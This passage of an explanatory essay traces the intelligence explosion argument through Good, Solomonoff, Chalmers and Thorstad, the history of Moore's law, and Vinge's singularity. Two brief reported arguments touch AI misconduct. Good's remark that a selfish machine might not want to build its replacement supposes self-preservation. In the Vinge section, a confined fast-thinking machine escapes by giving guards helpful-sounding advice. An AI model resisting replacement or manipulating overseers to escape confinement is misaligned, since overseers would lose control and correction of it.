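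The definition makes the machine a better designer than people, but an explosion requires a machine that can design something better than itself. Chalmers argues that if people designed the first machine, and it can design a better machine than people can, then it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, as long as each machine is a better designer than the one that made it.

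An endless chain of ever better machines can produce very different growth curves. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 and each machine designs a successor with twice its own ability. After n designs, ability is 2ⁿ. The table shows when each design is finished, in years from the start, for three patterns of design time.

| Designs completed | Ability | Times of 1, ½, ¼ … years | Always 1 year | Times of 1, 2, 4 … years |
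|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.75 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.94 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.998 | 10 | 1,023 |

If ability starts at 1, each machine is twice as good as its designer, and the first design takes a year, growth depends on how long later designs take. If design times halve, infinitely many designs fit into two years. Ability at the end of each design is 2/(2 − t), where t is the time in years, so growth is hyperbolic. If every design takes a year, ability is 2ᵗ and growth is exponential. If design times double, ability is 1 + t and growth is linear, even though each machine is still twice as good as its designer.

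The pattern depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Assume a machine with twice the ability does research twice as fast. If every doubling of ability requires the same amount of work, design times halve with each doubling. If each doubling requires twice as much work as the last, the extra speed and the extra work cancel, and every design takes a year. If each requires four times as much work as the last, design times double.

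Good's wording fits more than one of these. In a note to the 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before. Fast exponential growth would fit that definition, and a single large increase in the speed of research might too.

Ord shows that whether ability reaches infinity in a finite time depends much more on design times than on the size of each improvement. If every design takes at least some minimum time, ability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are. If design times shrink fast enough, ability can reach infinity even when each machine adds only a fixed amount. Design times can shrink towards zero and still not shrink fast enough. For example, times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on have no finite sum, so there is no date by which infinitely many designs are complete.

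Ord doubts that design times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. He thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replaced human researchers, settle into a much faster exponential once design times stopped falling, and then level off, as in an S-curve.

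### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked since the 1950s on how machines could learn from examples, gave the explosion a growth law. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he considered what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

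dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

According to the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubled computing power per dollar every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the equations gives

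dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term eventually dominates, so growth is hyperbolic, with p = 2 in the general growth equation. If R = 1, which is enough spending to buy machines equal to the whole human community in a year at the starting price, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. This takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth, so spending a hundred times less delays it by only about 17 years.

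In 1985, Solomonoff estimated that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, which he treated as roughly equivalent to the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. If $10 million a year were spent from 2025, his equation would reach infinity around 2036. He did not take this literally, and remarked that an infinity in a scientific equation usually means the equation has broken down. But he thought the research community might well grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to getting a century of advances, from relativity and the car to nuclear weapons and the computer, in one year.

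His result depends on A staying constant, so that a given community can always cut the cost of computing by the same percentage. He acknowledged that past reductions had depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and that expecting more was partly a matter of faith. The dates also depend on someone finding the necessary software. He thought that a general theory of machine problem-solving was the most critical bottleneck and might take one to fifty years.

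### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers calls Solomonoff's process a "speed explosion" because the same kind of researcher works faster and faster. In Good's process, the researchers become more and more intelligent. Either could happen without the other, but together they are more powerful. In Chalmers's example, a machine takes two years of subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Each generation takes half as much calendar time as the one before, so infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years.

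His main aim was to turn Good's argument into one whose premises people could examine separately. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
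3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using the abilities they have. A nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine would be a defeater.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human designers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In these arguments he judges intelligence only by behaviour, so neither depends on whether the machine would be conscious.

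The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods are easier to extend than others. A more accurate copy of a human brain, for example, is no more intelligent than the original. But a programmer can improve a program, and a better learning algorithm or longer training can produce a more capable system. Chalmers expects the first AI either to come from an extendible method or to help people find one.

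The step from AI+ to AI++ is the core of Good's argument, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 percent above the starting point, however many generations followed.

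The thesis concerns the size of each improvement, not how long it takes. Chalmers gets from "eventually" to "soon after" by adding that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain. He uses "soon after" to mean within decades and "before long" to mean within centuries, so his conclusion is compatible with exponential growth and even with some slower growth.

Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It works for any ability, possibly including programming, if having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with that ability. An explosion in programming ability would matter to most people only if other abilities, such as the ability to do science, rose with it. Chalmers regards how far they would rise as an open question.

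Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself, but he thinks a lack of motivation is more likely to prevent an explosion. People might choose not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors is not in their interest. Good had raised the second possibility in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead. Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries on his article in *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators* (2012).

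### Thorstad's objections and the replies

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, attacks the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might come close to the human level, but he rejects the claim that growth would keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

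Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that Chalmers offers very little for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's main example is Alan Turing. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this single case comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. They leave the thesis without much support, though they do not show that it is false.

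Diminishing returns are the most important of Thorstad's positive reasons for doubt. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work, whoever makes them. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad also cites Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which took eighteen times as much research effort to sustain in 2014 as in 1971.

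That rise is small compared with the improvement it produced. The period contains about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 15 percent more effort than the one before. If the same increase applied to the example of machines that double in ability and research speed with every design, each design would still take a little over 40 percent less time than the last, and ability would reach infinity after about 2.4 years instead of two. Diminishing returns alone would rule this out only if each doubling took at least twice as much effort as the last.

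*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, generalizes this condition. It calculates the returns to making AI more efficient and the returns to making it more capable, then divides each by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. An explosion occurs only if both results are greater than 1, so very high returns to efficiency cannot make up for low returns to capability.

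Thorstad's better objection is that growth in computing power need not bring equal growth in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. Ord's point about chess ratings partly answers this, since linear progress on a logarithmic scale is exponential on a linear one. But the relevant scale for an intelligence explosion is the speed of research, which chess ratings don't measure.

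If Thorstad is right, each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount to research speed. If each doubling took the same amount of work, the first design would take one year, and the next ones ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on. As Ord showed, research speed would then never become infinite, but it would still grow roughly exponentially, nearly tripling every year. With the 15 percent increase in effort from Moore's law included, design times fall to about four months by the seventh design and then lengthen, until the thirtieth takes almost two years. In this example, either objection alone still allows very fast growth, but together they gradually bring it to a halt.

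The reply to this depends on the number of researchers, not on how clever they are. More computing power, or more efficient software, lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher at once. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", since the machines need not become any more intelligent. Whether twice as many copies would do twice as much research is in dispute. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, replies to Thorstad and other sceptics. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, one critic objected that copies of an AI are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. The reply was that copies can retrain, come up with new ideas and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to take less and less talented ones. The critic answered that a couple of copies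 might add output in proportion, but that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would have all her blind spots. Both effects are plausible, and nobody in the exchange measured which is larger.

Thorstad also gives bottlenecks as a reason to expect slower growth. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. AI research may depend on steps that are hard to speed up, such as mining materials and building factories. In the doubling example, if a tenth of the first year's design work cannot be sped up, every design takes at least about five weeks. Ability then no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it would still grow about a thousandfold a year if the work did not get harder. A tenfold limit would also allow the tenfold speed-up that Ord considers dangerous.

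Thorstad adds that growth eventually meets physical limits. Chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them. Ord points out that an explosion could stop well before any ultimate limit, because of a lack of suitable training data or the shortcomings of a particular kind of chip or algorithm. Growth in machine intelligence would therefore almost certainly stop at some point, but it is unknown whether machines would be far beyond human intelligence by then.

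*Rebooting the singularity* also distinguishes a weak from a strong singularity hypothesis. Its abstract describes the weak version as much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A talk titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly holds that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad objected that proponents of a weak version, with no accelerating growth and no machines far beyond human intelligence, were backing away from their earlier claims. He called it an entirely different claim that needed separate discussion.

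He is right that evidence for the weak claim does not support the strong one. But Good did not write that growth would accelerate. Good predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence, so a version of the claim in which they stop near the human level omits part of his prediction, but one in which they far surpass it at a steady exponential rate does not.

### What AI researchers think of the argument

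Thorstad writes that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers about a related argument, that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29 percent thought this argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct. Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and a majority gave the argument about an even chance or better. That majority includes people who were undecided, so it is not comparable with the 29 percent.

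The question also describes a weaker claim than Thorstad's hypothesis. A researcher could expect a tenfold acceleration and still doubt that it would continue, or that machines would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Both surveys were conducted before AI systems did much AI research, so respondents were judging the feedback loop largely in theory.

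## Moore's law, the model case of exponential progress

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years, has held well. Thorstad's transistor counts for 1972 and 2022 are 25 doublings apart, or one every two years. Ray Kurzweil later extended the trend to technology in general, while Thorstad cites Moore's law as evidence that progress keeps getting harder. Gordon Moore's claim was much narrower than either of theirs, and he revised it after ten years.

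### The 1965 forecast

Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when *Electronics* magazine asked him to predict the next ten years of the chip industry. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) is mainly about cost. A chip, or integrated circuit, has many components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon. At first, adding components makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. But it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip. In any given year, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a certain number of components per chip. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and wrote that it had roughly doubled every year.

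Moore saw no reason why this yearly doubling should not continue for at least ten years, and predicted 65,000 components for 1975. Ten doublings from 50 would give only about 51,000, but he worked from a graph whose vertical axis counted doublings. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) explains that the first point was a single transistor from 1959, or 2⁰, and the last was a chip with about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet released, close to 2⁶, or 64. Six doublings had taken six years, and ten more would give 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

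According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, this line was based on five data points. Moore called it "a pretty long extrapolation" in Gibbs's interview *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), and said precision did not matter to his argument that chips would make electronics cheap.

Moore did check that a chip with 65,000 components was physically possible. With the manufacturing methods of 1965, a transistor fitted into a square two thousandths of an inch wide. At that size, 250,000 fit in a square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch. Manufacturers could therefore meet the forecast without making components smaller, mainly by packing them more closely and producing fewer defective chips. They nearly managed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years, which would give half the number of components Moore predicted.

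### The 1975 revision

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded. That year, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, he divided the growth since 1959 among three causes. The last column of the table gives each of his factors as a number of doublings.

| Cause of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Less wasted space | about 100 | 6.7 |
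| Together | about 65,000 | 16 |

Engineers had gained most by removing the empty space between components, but little was left. Moore thought removing the rest could contribute at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone had given just over nine doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months. Moore rounded this and predicted a doubling every two years.

This was a better kind of forecast than the first, because Moore had looked for the causes of the trend and found one that was about to run out. He still got the timing wrong. He expected yearly doubling to last until about 1980, because Intel was developing a very dense new type of memory chip. But radiation from the chip's packaging wiped stored data, so Intel dropped the design and the slowdown began immediately.

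In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) argues that the law looks so accurate partly because people kept revising it. Changing the doubling time makes a large difference over twenty years. Doubling every year multiplies a quantity by a million, every 18 months by ten thousand, and every two years by a thousand. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling time of 26 months, which gives a factor of 600 over twenty years.

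Mollick also found that Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore wanted to show the most complex chips that manufacturers could make, and no chip on sale in those years came close to that limit. Including those chips would have made the line much less regular. Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph for a wider audience in 1977 without explaining the omission.

### What the law does not cover

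Moore's law is about the number of components, but people often use the name for the speed of computers, as in the popular version that performance doubles every 18 months. Moore told Gibbs that he had never said this. Speed can change while the number of components stays the same. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which carried out 20 million instructions a second in 1989. A version sold two years later carried out 41 million with the same number of transistors.

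Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped growing exponentially while transistor counts continued to. It rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, a factor of 400. Extending that exponential to 2025 would have predicted more than 5,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz. Someone who tracked only transistor counts would have missed this change.

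More transistors do not make a computer proportionally more useful, and transistor counts are an even poorer measure of progress in general. Aghion and colleagues point out, for example, that faster computing did not bring faster economic growth. Moore noticed that people had begun to attach his name to almost any exponential change in technology, and he made fun of careless extrapolation, including his own. In 1975 he had written that silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, would probably keep growing as fast as the chips. A colleague later pointed out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000, but in 2006 the industry was using wafers about 12 inches across.

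### Why smaller transistors stopped running faster

After 1975, most of the growth in density came from making components smaller. If each side of a component shrinks by 30 percent, its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was, so about twice as many fit in the same space.

For about thirty years, shrinking also made chips faster without making them hotter. Moore had mentioned this effect in 1965, and Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for it in 1974. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

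P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. The table shows what happens when engineers shrink every dimension by 30 percent. Each number is a multiple of the old value.

| | Lower voltage, faster clock | Same voltage, faster clock | Same voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
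| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

In the first column, the chip has twice as many transistors, runs 43 percent faster and produces no more heat per unit of area. These results depend on lowering the voltage with every generation, which engineers could no longer do by the mid-2000s. At very low voltages, transistors do not switch off properly, so current leaks through them even when they are idle. The insulation had also become a source of leakage. Moore shows an Intel transistor whose insulating layer was only a couple of molecules thick, which let electrons tunnel through it. Intel was testing a new material that cut this leakage more than a hundredfold, but that did not allow engineers to resume lowering the voltage with every generation.

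If the voltage stays fixed and the clock gets faster, the heat per unit of area doubles with every generation. Even at the same clock speed, it rises by 43 percent. Manufacturers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps with work that a program can divide among the cores, but much less with work it has to do in sequence.

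### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

Transistor density is still rising, but far more slowly than before. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. According to TSMC, a typical chip of this generation fits about 15 percent more transistors into the same area than one of the previous generation, which was about two years older. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have meant a gain of 100 percent.

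The number of transistors in a product has grown faster than the number on each piece of silicon, because designers now join separate pieces. Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces, while its predecessor had 80 billion on one, so each piece holds only 30 percent more. Whether Moore's law still holds therefore depends partly on whether "chip" means a single piece or the whole product.

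The cost per transistor is harder to establish, because manufacturers do not publish what they charge for a wafer. But the gain in density limits how far the cost can have fallen. Moore noted in 2006 that the price of finished silicon had stayed near a billion dollars an acre throughout his career, so doubling the density halved the cost of a transistor. If that price were still constant, fitting 15 percent more transistors in the same area would make each one only 13 percent cheaper. Each generation needs more expensive equipment, so the real fall is probably smaller, and the cost may have risen.

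In September 2022, well before the 2-nanometre generation, Jensen Huang of Nvidia considered Moore's law dead and Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, did not, according to doc.surf's *Moore's law*. Neither was a neutral judge, because Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips and Intel had built much of its reputation on keeping the law going.

Computing is still getting cheaper, even though shrinking transistors is no longer cheap. Genewein and colleagues report that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which means it doubles roughly every 20 months. Much of this growth has to come from something other than transistor density, such as processors built specially for AI that do less precise arithmetic.

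### The forecast as a target

Moore told Gibbs in 1997 that his prediction had become partly self-fulfilling. Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they spent whatever it took. To shrink transistors, a chipmaker also needs other companies to have new materials and machines ready at the same time, and a shared forecast gives all of them a date to work towards.

The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore and Intel did this deliberately. They depended on suppliers, so they promoted the law throughout the industry and established the national and later international roadmaps, which set out what chip manufacturing should achieve and by when. Lécuyer also regards the law as a way to sell chips and beat competitors, and thinks managing the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

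Some of the best evidence that the target mattered is that chipmakers began to beat it. Moore writes that the industry used to introduce a new manufacturing generation every three years, and that the international roadmap made this a formal goal. Once companies recognised the pace, they tried to get ahead of each other and moved to a new generation every two years. If physics alone had set the pace, recognising it should not have changed it. But demand for computers was also growing, and Moore does not separate the two effects.

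Mollick gives more weight to competition from Japan. Around 1980, American manufacturers tried to use advanced techniques in their 64-kilobit memory chips, ran into problems and were late. Previously, such delays would have held back the whole generation. This time Japanese companies had improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead, and reached the market almost two years earlier. After that, a company that fell behind the curve could expect to lose its customers. Moore joked to Gibbs that his law was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese industry, because memory chip capacity went up fourfold each generation and Japanese companies "could multiply by four as well as any of us".

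Self-fulfilment cannot explain the whole trend. The number of components was already doubling every year before Moore published anything, and he told Mollick that he did not think anyone was planning their business around his forecast in 1975. Companies wanted faster clocks as much as more transistors, but clock speeds levelled off anyway. A target can help companies coordinate and persuade them to spend more, but only while it is physically achievable.

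Bits&Chips reports a different explanation from Walden Rhines, a former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics. He thinks the steady pace comes from a learning curve, which is common in manufacturing. Costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

c = c₀·N^(−b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, N is the number made so far, and c₀ and b are constants. If N grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the cost falls exponentially too, as e^(−bgt). Moore writes that for a time in the 1970s the industry made more transistors each year than in all previous years combined. On this explanation, time alone does not lower the cost, and progress slows when production grows more slowly. This is compatible with a self-fulfilling target, since companies that believe in the curve will build factories early and so increase production.

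### Eighteen times as many researchers

All these explanations leave room for rising effort, and the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it. They treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports the eighteenfold rise in research effort on Moore's law that Thorstad cites. Since the growth rate stayed roughly constant, each researcher's contribution must have fallen by the same factor. The paper reports the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity in the other industries, products and companies it covers.

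Moore had observed this from inside the industry. He told Gibbs that advances engineers used to make "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs. Intel was spending about $2.5 billion on research that year, up from $1.9 billion the year before, and a single factory could cost about the same amount. In 2006 he said that equipment costs were rising exponentially and capital costs were growing faster than the industry's revenue.

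The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is about 7 percent a year, or a doubling roughly every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, and each doubling of density had taken 15 percent more work than the last, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but only about ten doublings would have occurred by 2014 instead of 21. Density would have risen by a factor of about a thousand instead of two million, and the next doubling would have taken eight years. This corresponds to an exponent p of about 0.8 in the general growth equation, so growth would have been slower than exponential. The straight line on the logarithmic plot therefore depended on exponential growth in research effort.

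Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and colleagues chose an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling therefore adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it seems unsurprising that it takes more people. Productivity has risen enormously if it is measured by the density each researcher adds.

As with chess ratings, both descriptions are correct, but they are useful for different questions. Predicting whether the exponential will continue requires knowing how much research effort each further doubling will take, which Bloom and colleagues measured. If the number of researchers keeps rising at the same rate, another 43 years of Moore's law would require more than 300 times as many as in the early 1970s. The density curve doesn't show this, because it looks the same whether the effort behind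 it is constant or rising. The AI scaling laws of the 2020s do include the growing inputs in the formula.

Moore did not think that the growth in computing was leading to a singularity. In 2008 he told *IEEE Spectrum* that he was a sceptic and that one was unlikely, at least for a long time. He could imagine machines with more intellectual ability than people. But he thought that human evolution had produced much more than intellect, including the ability to use our hands, and he did not see how machines would close that gap.

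## Vernor Vinge's singularity, 1983 to 1993

The singularity that Moore doubted was largely the idea of Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Vinge combined Good's intelligence explosion with the steady improvement of computer hardware, which let him suggest a date. He also claimed, as Good had not, that people cannot foresee what will happen after such an explosion.

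### From von Neumann to science fiction

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" before Vinge did. In *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of a friend who had died the year before, Ulam recalls a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not make clear which of them chose the word. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1957) show that Ulam wrote the first draft of the memoir hurriedly to meet a deadline, so this one sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought.

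In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, whereas a hyperbola simply goes to infinity at t∗. On the next page, Ulam compares von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to "analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. The technique cannot extend a function to a singular point. If the two mathematicians meant the phrase technically, they meant that extrapolation fails, not that growth becomes infinite. But Ulam doesn't explain the phrase, and it may have been only a figure of speech.

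Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. He thought that once machines matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, and the results would be "in some sense unknowable". He published the idea in a short column in *Omni* in January 1983, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column, he compares the transition to the centre of a black hole and describes it as a practical problem for novelists, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for its world to be intelligible.

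In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoids the problem by leaving the event out. Kirkus Reviews (1986) describes a small group of people who have travelled 50 million years into the future inside force fields that stop time. The rest of humanity vanished in the 23rd century, and the survivors do not know why. According to the Libertarian Futurist Society (1987), Vinge predicted in an afterword a real singularity that his readers might live to see.

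### The 1993 argument

Vinge gave the idea its best-known form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credits von Neumann with the word but thinks von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. Vinge calls superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected technology to produce more riches than people could ever properly absorb. His claim is narrower than von Neumann's and easier to check because it requires this one cause, whereas von Neumann's singularity could come from any technology that changed human life quickly enough.

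He saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

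The first three depend largely on hardware. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based mainly on the hardware trend. AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

This window is close to an estimate Vinge reports from a workshop in August 1992. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap takes about 20 years to close and the larger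 one about 66. Disagreement about neurons alone therefore moves the date from 2012 to 2058, a range nearly twice as wide as Vinge's window.

Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought intelligent machines would arrive only when hardware was well beyond the brain's power. The hardware trend could therefore suggest when such machines might become possible, but not when somebody would work out how to build them.

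Vinge's argument for runaway progress starts from evolution. Natural selection is slow because it tests every change in the real world. People can simulate the results of an idea in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would speed up progress again, including the creation of more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale".

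Vinge called this an "exponential runaway", though ever-shorter steps usually mean faster-than-exponential growth. In 1998 he explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and general relativity to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He had not meant that anything would become infinite.

He also argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. In his view, every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government feared the outcome.

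This argument fits badly with Vinge's criticism of Good. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, a country gains little by building it first. Competition could still lead to such a machine in small steps, because each step benefits whoever takes it. But a government that saw where the steps led would have a reason to stop, and to want its rivals to stop too. The argument is stronger against a ban by one country than against an agreement that all countries could enforce. Vinge was wary of pairing "inevitable" with "good", which he said had driven many successful ideologies whether or not their claims were true.

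The second half of the paper discusses intelligence amplification, Vinge's term for routes to superhuman intelligence that begin with people instead of machines. He thought it was probably easier than AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and proposed projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. He had hoped this path would be clearly safer but concluded that it was not. An early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a machine built from scratch might be more benign than a mind that had evolved to fight.

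### The fast-thinking dog

Vinge distinguished weakly superhuman intelligence, a human-level mind that runs faster, from strongly superhuman intelligence, which is better in some deeper way that he found hard to describe precisely. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. He thought it might if someone had cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

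Vinge worried even about weak superhumanity. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before anyone used them. Vinge replied with the example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. The prisoner has 114 years to think for every hour that passes outside, and would eventually find helpful-sounding advice that led to escape. Vinge thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour versions without them.

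The dog example is a problem for the runaway because it suggests that speed alone does not produce a better kind of mind. Fast human-level machines would still have to discover how to build one, a step that the philosopher Max More thought might take years, decades or even centuries. Human researchers already have human-level minds and have not managed it. Vinge would have to answer that minds working a million times faster would find the right rewiring sooner. They probably would, but they would still have to wait for experiments, so how much sooner depends on how much of the research consists of thinking.

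### Whether a runaway makes the future unknowable

The paper claims that progress will accelerate out of control once superhuman intelligence exists, and that nobody can foresee what comes next. Vinge made the second claim most strongly in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, recorded by Elon University, where he said things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

The second claim does not follow from the first, because very fast change can be predictable. Von Foerster's hyperbola gives a definite population for every date before it reaches infinity. A million weakly superhuman scientists would transform the world quickly, but people could describe much of their work in advance, since it would be familiar research done faster. Slow change can also be unforeseeable. The economist Robin Hanson observed that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants' world might be very hard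 to imagine after a billion years of improving technology. Vinge was unusual in expecting such a world within a few decades. A runaway would bring that world sooner, but it would have to be incomprehensible for some other reason.

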